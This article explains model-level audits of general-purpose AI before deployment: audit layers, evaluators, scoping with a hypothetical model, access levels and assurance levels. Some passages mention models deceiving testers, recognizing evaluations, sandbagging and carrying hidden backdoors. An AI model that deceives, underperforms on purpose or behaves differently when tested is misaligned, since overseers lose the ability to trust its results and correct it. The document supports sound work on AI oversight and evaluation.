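# Model-level audits of general-purpose AI models before deployment

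## What a model-level audit is and who carries it out

A model-level audit examines the abilities, limits, behavior and documentation of a trained general-purpose AI model, apart from any one product. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An audit before deployment happens while the developer can still retrain the model, add protections or hold it back, and before anyone has settled what people will use it for.

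Model-level audits are unusual because the auditor does not know how the model will be used. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing as a field to a 2014 article. Most of the procedures that followed dealt with a single application, such as recruitment software or medical diagnosis. New York City, for instance, requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform hiring decisions. The auditor of a hiring tool knows who the applicants are, what a wrong answer looks like and which law applies, but the auditor of a general-purpose model lacks this information because the same model may end up drafting contracts, tutoring children and writing code for a bank. Its developer cannot list the uses in advance either.

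### What the auditor has in hand

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to process text or images. Developers produce the weights in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a program takes passages from a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and has the model predict how each passage continues. The program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more likely. After enough rounds, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Nobody has to label the passages by hand, because the real continuation serves as the correct answer. Developers also don't have to specify a purpose for the model at this stage, and after pre-training alone it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

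Post-training uses much less data and shapes how the model responds. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers. Often, people also compare the model's outputs, and training then makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. At this stage the model learns to answer questions and to refuse some requests. Users can also steer the finished model without changing its weights, by putting instructions or worked examples into the prompt, which is the text they send it.

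Developers save a model's weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Strictly, an auditor's findings apply only to the checkpoint tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the practical problems of outside testing. Developers update models during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. Providers with overloaded servers switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice, and testers have little means of finding out.

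Most outside testers never have the model's weights. They reach the model through an interface, usually an API, which lets their program send text to the developer's machines and receive text back. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then copy and inspect them. If the weights are not published, testers must negotiate with the developer for any access beyond the interface.

The model is also distinct from the system and the application. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as standing instructions, input and output filters, web search or access to files. An application is a system offered for a particular use, such as a program that summarizes patients' records for a hospital. If a tester asks for help with making a poison and gets a refusal, the tester may not be able to tell from the interface whether it comes from post-training or from a filter. A refusal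 learned in post-training goes with the weights into other products, but a downstream provider (a company that builds a product on someone else's model) may not have a filter that the developer runs on its own website.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "audit" for anything from a formal inspection to informal testing with trick questions. Brundage and colleagues, 48 authors from universities, policy institutes and some of the organizations that do the testing, offer stricter definitions.

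They define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. An evaluation starts from an open question and produces a measurement, such as how many of 500 biology questions a model answers correctly. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and their example is a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. The verifier may conclude that the claim is true, that it is false, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. "Assessment" is a loose term that covers both evaluation and verification.

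In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organization meets the relevant standards. The group defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. For frontier AI, it also requires that a third party conduct the audit, that the audit include both evaluation and verification, and that the auditor have deep and secure access to non-public information.

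Suppose a developer states in its system card (the report published with a model on its tests, abilities and risks) that the model gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. An outside evaluator could run a set of questions and report a score. To verify the statement, someone would have to check that the developer ran the tests it describes on the version it is about to release, and got the results it published. An auditor would do both, compare the outcome with a standard, and report a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements, which a company prepares and an outside accountant examines.

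Audits also differ in whether the auditor has a standard to apply. In a compliance audit, as Mökander and colleagues use the term, the auditor checks a model or a company against predefined rules. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the model or company works, to find and control dangers, including ones that nobody has written down yet. A compliance audit can end in a clear pass or fail, but only if there are suitable rules to apply. In 2023, standards for language models had yet to emerge, and sector-specific rules assume a particular use, which a general-purpose model does not have. Mökander and colleagues concluded that compliance audits alone were unlikely to provide adequate assurance, and they proposed open-ended risk audits for the model itself. Laws and codes of practice have appeared since, but Brundage and colleagues still describe standards for assessing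 frontier AI as nascent, so auditors still need to ask open-ended questions.

### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues proposed to divide the auditing of language models into three layers.

A governance audit looks at the company that builds the model. The auditor reviews whether the company's procedures can identify the risks, compiles a chronological record of the model's development, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires the widest access of all, to staff, premises and internal documents.

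A model audit looks at the model itself, after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to specific applications. The auditor needs the same access to the technical system as the developer has, including the training data, but does not need to see how the company runs itself. (In 2023 the authors had pre-trained models chiefly in mind. Developers now put a general-purpose model through post-training before they release it, so an auditor will usually want to examine the result of that too.)

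An application audit covers a product built on the model. The auditor checks whether the product's intended use is legal and fits the uses the model's developer had in mind, then tracks the product's effects on people, including after release. The auditor typically needs only the access an outsider would have.

"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" argues that governance, model and application audits work only in combination. The model auditor documents the model's known limits, and the application auditor checks whether the product respects them. Records of how products behave in use go back to the developer, who can redesign the model accordingly. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for taking those records into account.

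Companies already had governance audits in information technology and safety engineering, and application audits were also well established. The model layer between them lacked suitable methods. Existing methods for auditing AI technology started from either a system's purpose or its observed effects, and an unreleased general-purpose model has neither. Earlier audits of the technology itself had dealt with systems that do one job in a well-defined setting, such as reading radiology images or detecting corporate fraud. Mökander and colleagues argued that those methods would need significant modification to detect the risks of a language model, and they presented the structured, independent audit at the model layer as their scheme's main addition.

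They gave the model audit two purposes. The first is to inform redesign, in which the developer uses the auditor's findings about the model's limitations to retrain it or to rule out certain uses in its license terms. The second is to tell outsiders, especially the companies that will build on the model, what it can and cannot do. The methods overlap a good deal, but the two audiences need different documents. A developer can act on a rough finding about last week's checkpoint, while a hospital's software supplier needs a statement about the version it will receive.

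Mökander and colleagues call it a false dichotomy to say that auditors should examine applications instead of models because harm happens in applications. Some problems, such as those in the training data, are easier to deal with before hundreds of companies have built on the model, and a developer is responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages it controls. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

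The objection still partly holds for harms that depend on context. A model auditor can find that the training data reflect past injustices, but whether a product discriminates unlawfully depends on what it is used to decide, about whom and in which country. Mökander and colleagues accept that auditors can say little about this at the model layer.

A second criticism, from the opposite direction, is that the model is too small a thing to audit. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction error," their name for judging a whole from one of its parts. Risk also comes from the hardware and from the company's security and decisions, and a model can do damage inside the company without ever reaching the public. Even an excellent report on a model's behavior will not help much if someone steals the weights a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organization,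 with tests of the model as one component. The dispute is about what a model-level audit can support on its own, and neither group of critics proposes skipping it.

### Who does the work

The first candidates to carry out an audit are the developer's own teams, which have the access, computing power and staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that outside assessors apply only a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. But internal teams work for a company that wants to release the model, and they may come under pressure to narrow the audit or sign off early. Mökander and colleagues concluded from this conflict of interest that external audits are required, though they added that external auditors cannot do their work without the developer's active cooperation. They did not settle who the external auditors should be, but listed private firms paid by the developer, government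 agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organizations as options, each with a precedent in another industry.

So far, a small group of specialists and a few government bodies have carried out model-level audits. Among the private evaluators, Brundage and colleagues name METR, best known for measuring how much work models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden aims; SecureBio, which covers biological risks; and Irregular, which covers cybersecurity. Others, such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, specialize in trying to break the safeguards meant to stop harmful use.

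The UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published under its old name, the institute saw its role as checking companies' claims, helping developers improve their safeguards and keeping the government informed. It noted that a state body can bring national security expertise to the tests. It did not see its role as certifying models as safe because it considered the science too young. The institute depends on developers in another country for early access, and at one point the Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it before release. The administration dropped that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's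 testing of AI models* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated both. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

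It is less clear exactly what CAISI tests for. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that the center would have to define and publish this, in comments quoted by Cybersecurity Dive at the time. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that, as of September, the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August.

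The center's own position has also become less secure. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), as of November 2026 it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the center more attention and money. Unpublished tests may be useful to the developer and the government, but they give no assurance to anyone else.

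Most of these bodies' work is evaluation, which falls short of a full audit. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing in their sense "does not yet exist." Their survey of practice as of December 2025 found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those given access before release often had only days, and rarely more than a few weeks. Evaluators mainly tested abilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception, and they rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internals. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

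METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models might commit sabotage is at least a partial exception. METR examined the developer's reasoning as well as the model's scores, which outside bodies rarely do. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR.

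## Deciding what to examine when no use is fixed

Each of these bodies has to decide what to test before it can start testing a model. When a product has one job, such as finding tumors in chest X-rays, that job largely determines the test material, the pass mark and which errors matter most.

A pass mark means little unless the model's use is known. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Even two buyers of the same product can need different tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives an example in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. One company that screens job applicants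 with AI may worry most about missing strong candidates, and another about letting through unqualified ones.

A general-purpose model that scores 80% on medical questions might be good enough for a quiz game but dangerous in an emergency room. Auditors can't test for every use, because people can ask the model almost anything. So they narrow the task by looking for properties that matter in many uses, working back from a particular harm, or starting from someone else's list of risks.

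### Properties that carry over into many uses

Mökander and colleagues recommend that auditors choose characteristics that meet three criteria. Each characteristic should be socially and ethically relevant, meaning it is directly linked to a known risk of language models. It should be predictably transferable, so that it affects the products companies build on the model. And auditors should be able to measure it with the tools and methods they have.

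A model's tendency to invent facts meets the transferability criterion fairly well, because it will probably appear in both legal and medical products. A chatty tone does not, because a downstream provider can change it with one line of standing instructions.

Mökander and colleagues give four examples of characteristics that qualify, and say that auditors can add others:

- Performance is how well the model does on various tasks. Auditors usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.
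- Robustness is how well the model copes with unexpected prompts, including ones that someone has designed to trip it up.
- Information security has a narrow meaning here: how hard it is to extract training data from the model.
- Truthfulness covers both how often the model produces falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. One benchmark from before 2023, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and the result is a single percentage.

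They warn that a strong score on TruthfulQA does not mean a model will be truthful in a specialized field. This weakens the claim that truthfulness transfers predictably. An auditor who relies on predictable transfer as a criterion is forecasting how products that don't exist yet will behave.

Auditors can study a chosen characteristic in two ways. They can examine something intrinsic to the model, such as whether its training data are complete and consistent. This requires no assumption about use, but it is often expensive and technically difficult with large datasets. They can also test the model on many possible uses, link the results to characteristics, and combine them under different weightings. Mökander and colleagues think the second way may be more fruitful for assessing performance.

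A combined score depends heavily on its weights. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about contracts correctly and 60% of questions about medicine. With 80% of the weight on contracts, its combined score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. With 80% on medicine, it is 66. The difference comes entirely from a guess about how people will use the model, which the auditor doesn't know. As in Wagstaff's mushroom example, a point gained in medicine may also be worth far more than a point gained in contracts. An auditor who reports a combined score should therefore also report the separate results and the weights, so that a hospital's supplier can ignore the contracts result.

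Auditors who strictly apply the criterion of measurability will never examine a risk that nobody knows how to measure, even if it is serious. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of a similar problem in grading, where evaluators who decide to grade answers automatically drift toward whatever a machine can score and away from what they wanted to know. The three criteria also help auditors choose only among candidates that somebody has already thought of.

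### Working back from a harm

Auditors can also use threat modeling, which means starting with a harm and working out who could cause it and by which steps. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, requires signatories to write scenarios for each large-scale risk they identify and use them to trace how the harm could come about.

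A criminal group with no expert hackers that wanted to shut down a town's water supply would have to find a way into the utility's network, write or adapt malicious code, reach the computers that run the pumps, and keep the staff from restarting them. An auditor can turn each step into a test. If such groups can already download suitable code, a model that writes it adds little, and the auditor's time is better spent on the step where these groups usually fail.

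A scenario also sets the standard for testers, who under the Code must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. The description of an attacker can be quite exact. For example, in its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes outside attackers who are roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

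Threat models work best when there is an attacker, or at least a chain of events that someone can write down. They are less useful for harms that build up slowly and unintentionally, such as users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. They also miss any route to harm that nobody imagined. To compensate, the Code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior without a fixed script. Brundage and colleagues found in their survey of current practice that companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models, so outsiders can rarely tell which routes an evaluation left out.

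### Starting from a fixed list

With a fixed list of dangers, auditors don't have to think of every one themselves, and a developer can't quietly leave out an awkward one. China's mandatory assessment uses such a list. The EU Code combines a short list with a procedure for adding to it.

The Code deals with "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess four of them. One is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The other two are large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which means using deception or personalized persuasion to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

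Signatories must then compile a list of other possible risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to privacy, public mental health and animal welfare. Signatories take into account past incidents, what they know about similar models, and information from the AI Office, the EU body that receives their reports. For each candidate, they consider whether the risk is specific to the most advanced abilities, whether it would have a significant impact on the EU market, and whether it could spread at scale through the companies that use the model. They also consider how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. Finally, they consider whether the risk might come from an ability, such as working without supervision, a tendency, such as discriminatory bias, or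 a circumstance, such as access to other software or a very large number of users.

This procedure will exclude many ordinary faults. A model that gets drug doses wrong could cause serious harm in a clinic, but weaker models make the same mistake, so the risk is hard to call specific to the most advanced abilities. The downstream provider that supplies the clinic would still want to know about the error. A list can also go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code recommended that the Commission review it regularly, for instance every two years, and allow emergency updates in rare cases.

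Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk for audits: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, information security failures, and "emergent social phenomena," such as addiction to AI or AI's role in self-harm. They judge that the EU Code covers the first three fully and the fourth partially, while the California and New York laws on advanced AI fully cover only information security and omit social phenomena.

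Brundage and colleagues tested their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did no very significant harm, such as made-up citations in a textbook. This is only moderate support, because the database contains only incidents that have already happened and that somebody noticed. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analytical work.

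Auditors have good reason to combine several ways of choosing what to examine, since each misses different topics. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly recommends combining threat modeling, tests of dangerous abilities and incident reporting for risk management in general.

### An example with ten topics and 60 days

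Suppose a developer is about to release Tern, a hypothetical model that writes text and code and can operate other software. Three auditors have four weeks to examine it, a total of 60 working days. They reserve 10 days for setting up, following up on unexpected results and writing the report, which leaves 50 for planned tests.

Nobody has a formula for how many days of testing would be enough. In *New paper in Science* (2026), a notice about research its AI Office co-wrote, the European Commission acknowledges that deciding how much testing to do "is not straightforward." More days are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even a limited audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000.

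The auditors start with ten topics. Four are the Code's specified risks, four are based on the characteristics that Mökander and colleagues suggest, and two came up in a meeting. They score each topic from 1 to 3 on each criterion. A score of 1 on any criterion rules the topic out, because even an important topic can't be examined if nobody can measure it.

| Topic | Relevant | Transferable | Measurable | Total | Days for a full test | Final decision |
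|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 | Full test |
| Memorized personal data | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | Full test |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 | Full test |
| Factual accuracy | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Full test |
| Reliability on oddly worded prompts | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | Omitted, no time |
| Performance in smaller European languages | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | Omitted, no time |
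| Loss of human control | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 | Full test |
| Manipulation of large populations | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Four-day trial |
| Unlawful discrimination in hiring | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Omitted, depends on use |
| Skill at chess | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Omitted, irrelevant |

Manipulation gets a 1 for measurability because three people can't observe a change in a population's beliefs in four weeks. Discrimination in hiring fails because the answer depends on the employer and the country. Chess would be the easiest topic to measure, but it is unrelated to any risk that worries the auditors.

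Tern's developer has signed the EU Code and needs results on all four specified risks, so the auditors add 10 days for loss of control and a four-day trial on manipulation. Taking the remaining topics in order of their totals would leave no time for either, because the six that scored 8 or 9 would use up the 50 days available. To free 14 days, the auditors drop the languages and the oddly worded prompts. They keep factual accuracy, which has the same total as these two, because it scored higher on relevance.

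The scores are judgments, and small changes in them can alter the plan. If the auditors had given oddly worded prompts a 3 for relevance, that topic would have totaled 9 and pushed out factual accuracy. They should set the scores before they see any results, so that no one can lower a topic's score because early findings were embarrassing. They still need some freedom to widen the audit if they find something serious. Brundage and colleagues warn that if the scope is narrow, a company can formally meet its commitments while critical risks go unexamined.

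The auditors then record their choices in a scope statement. Casper (2025), in *Audit Cards*, includes the scope of the evaluation among six kinds of context that auditors should report. Brundage and colleagues call for a scope section that lists what the auditors excluded and why, for example because they lacked resources, the topic did not apply, or the company denied them access. The Canadian government takes a similar line in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, where the aim is to let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation. For Tern, the statement might read:

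> The auditors examined the March 2 checkpoint of Tern for help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, memorized personal data, and factual accuracy in English. They ran a four-day trial on manipulation, which supports no conclusion about effects on large populations. They did not test smaller European languages or oddly worded prompts because they lacked time. They did not assess discrimination in hiring, which depends on how the employer uses the model and on national law. They did not consider emotional dependence among users.

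The last sentence is there because nobody proposed emotional dependence at the start, so it never had a row in the table. A company planning to build a companion app on Tern now knows it has to study the matter itself. A company with Estonian customers learns from the sentence about languages that it has to do its own study too. If the report had left these sentences out, both companies might have assumed that the auditors had checked and found nothing wrong.

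### Can a finite set of tests describe a general model?

Raji and colleagues would doubt that we can learn about a model's general ability from any such table. They compare AI benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and other rooms, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues take their examples from an earlier generation of AI. GLUE was a set of English tests that its designers presented as a measure of general language understanding. The designers informally asked colleagues for task ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them to fewer than ten, largely on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward formats. They did not derive the tasks from a theory of what understanding language requires, so a high score showed little more than that a model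 could do those tasks. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tests would not solve this problem.

Raji and colleagues are right about general ability, but an audit need not measure it. They recommend tests of concrete, well-defined tasks and, for broader questions, other methods, including audits and adversarial testing. A finding that Tern invents sources when answering a given set of legal questions is useful even if nobody knows what fraction of all possible questions the set represents.

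An audit can also establish that a danger exists with a few tests, while a reassuring conclusion needs much more coverage. If Tern breaks into a realistic test network once, the auditors know that it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails 50 times, they know only that their methods did not get it to succeed. A reassuring conclusion therefore has to stay within what the auditors tried. Brundage and colleagues give an example of suitable wording, in which the auditors say that they found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks and specify that they had three weeks and API access.

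The objection still applies to combining many uses into a weighted score. If the auditors published one number for Tern and called it "overall safety," they would again be presenting a limited set of uses as if it covered every use.

### What an audit of one model can miss

Brundage and colleagues object that accurate findings about one model can still mislead people about the company's overall risk. The choice of model may be one cause, because a developer usually has many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditors might find that the public version of Tern is well controlled while the developer's own engineers use a riskier version every day.

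The EU Code partly deals with this by defining "model" broadly. In risk assessment, the term covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. If auditors have time for only one version, they can at least ask for a list of the others and name the ones they did not test. They would have to rely on the developer for the list because, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors cannot detect undisclosed systems in an audit of a few weeks.

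The product may also change after the audit while the weights stay the same. The developer might give Tern access to a new tool, relax a filter, or start sending some users' requests to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and propose that auditors attach conditions to their findings, stating the model version, safety settings and form of release to which the conclusions apply, and which changes would call for a new review. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to call for one. If the model is open-ended, downstream providers will also make many of the changes, and they may not tell anyone.

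The hardest error to avoid comes from combining parts that are safe separately. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but answer a series of innocent-looking questions spread over several. It may also behave differently once a company builds it into an agent, a program that takes many steps and uses other software with little supervision. Conversely, good controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low. Auditors can test combinations the developer already plans to offer, and under the Code, signatories are to take into account reasonably foreseeable software around the model. Auditors can't test products that nobody has designed yet, so a company that connects Tern to a bank's payment system would still have to test the combination itself.

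## Agreeing on access, time and the right to publish

Tern's auditors can carry out their plan only on terms the developer accepts. Before testing starts, the two sides must agree on which checkpoint the auditors will get, how far they can look inside it, what background information they will receive, how many days they will have, and who decides what becomes public. Developers usually settle these points in one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see. According to Brundage and colleagues, this gives developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

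Auditors want to test the version that customers will use, but it may not exist until shortly before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change a great deal in the last 20 business days before release, leaving evaluators with findings about the wrong version. Tern's auditors could start on the March 2 checkpoint and reserve a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one. Auditors also need to know that the developer's servers are running the agreed version properly. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to try a few questions first, compare the results with the developer's own scores, and investigate any large gap.

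### How far inside the model the auditors can see

With black-box access, auditors send prompts and read the model's responses. They sometimes also see the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer, which can help them tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Black-box testing can reveal dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards before release. But no set of prompts covers everything a user might type, and the results depend on the testers' skill at prompting. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off.

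Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. A model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose each token in a dangerous three-token answer has probability 0.1 given the text before it, so Tern gives that answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Auditors who sample 100 answers will miss it about 90% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 100 is about 0.90. If the developer shares the probabilities, auditors can calculate the 0.001 directly, but only if they already know which answer to look for. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, in which auditors train the model further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that post-training had suppressed, so it gives a better idea of the most the model can do.

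With white-box access, auditors can read and change the values the model computes while producing an answer. They can look for internal patterns associated with lying and for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. They can also disturb the model's internal state to see whether an ability appears that no prompt had brought out. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model, so it is hard to say how much more Tern's auditors would find.

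The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" do not have fixed boundaries. Charnock and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, in a package they call black-box. A contract for "black-box access" could therefore include or exclude these outputs, so it is safer to list each item the auditor will receive.

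### Background information and time

Auditors also need information they can't get from the model itself. If Tern declines to answer a chemistry question, its standing instructions may show whether the developer told it to decline. Charnock and colleagues sort such information into four groups: training data, the settings and tools the model will have once deployed, the developer's own evaluations, and its safeguards. Within each group, a developer can reveal a little or a lot. For its own evaluations, the least it can offer is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full reports and transcripts, auditors can check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

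Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo measured low rates of deception but worried that the model might have recognized the tests. A few days leave little time to investigate such a concern. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

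The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and even draft the results report before their time with the model begins. In advice summarized in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French evaluation institute recommends first working out which results would change somebody's decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where those find something.

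Deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule. Auditors who can see token probabilities need fewer samples to get a precise result. Extra documents help less, because auditors don't have time to read them in a week. Some kinds of access have no substitute. For example, a backdoor may stay hidden from black-box testers even if they have the whole training dataset.

### What the EU Code means by "appropriate"

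Signatories of the EU Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, this can mean best practice, which developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. It can also mean the state of the art, which goes beyond accepted practice to the forefront of research, or something more innovative still. The Code is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods, a minimum that Tern's four weeks just meet.

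The Code does not say which forms of access count as best practice or as the state of the art, or which models need more than the minimum. Following best practice is not always enough to comply, either. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap:

- Access Level 1 is their reading of best practice. Evaluators get black-box access, including chains of thought, several checkpoints and versions without safeguards, plus basic information and 20 business days. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
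- Access Level 2 is their reading of the state of the art, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. It adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the responses of the safety filters, and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests.
- Access Level 3 goes beyond the state of the art, with white-box access, full internal reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

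These levels are the authors' interpretation of the Code, and they accept that others may read it differently. They also used only public information, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately. Still, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time even for Access Level 1, and the authors found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. They consider Access Level 2 "clearly within reach" because developers have offered individual elements of it, which is weaker evidence than one developer offering them all.

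### How much confidence the terms can support

Brundage and colleagues start with how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The readiness dates are estimates they made in January 2026, and the later dates assume significant investment.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness | What it can largely rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
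| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought, logits and filters on or off; a little non-public information | Private test sets, limited attacks on safeguards, document review, key interviews | Possible now | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across departments | Repeating some internal tests, extensive attacks on safeguards, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled |
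| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, research on model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, weights, deployment settings, short-notice inspections | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

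At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. That may be reasonable with an honest developer that might have made mistakes, but neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 would expose a sophisticated fraud. With three people and four weeks, the audit of Tern can reach AAL-1 at best. The higher levels also require auditors to examine the company itself, so testing one model isn't enough, however much technical access the auditors have.

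Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year.

### What the existing standards ask for

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the property they are testing. Where relevant, they should also get the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's test results and any known weaknesses. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. Payment can't depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage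 and colleagues support these rules but consider them insufficient, because an evaluator on a fixed fee may still fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh.

The government network's guide mostly covers what evaluators do once they have access. They should record the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on, and keep complete logs. In a companion paper on what to share, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends maximum transparency by default. Evaluators would hold back only sensitive material, such as methods of getting around safeguards or test questions about weapons.

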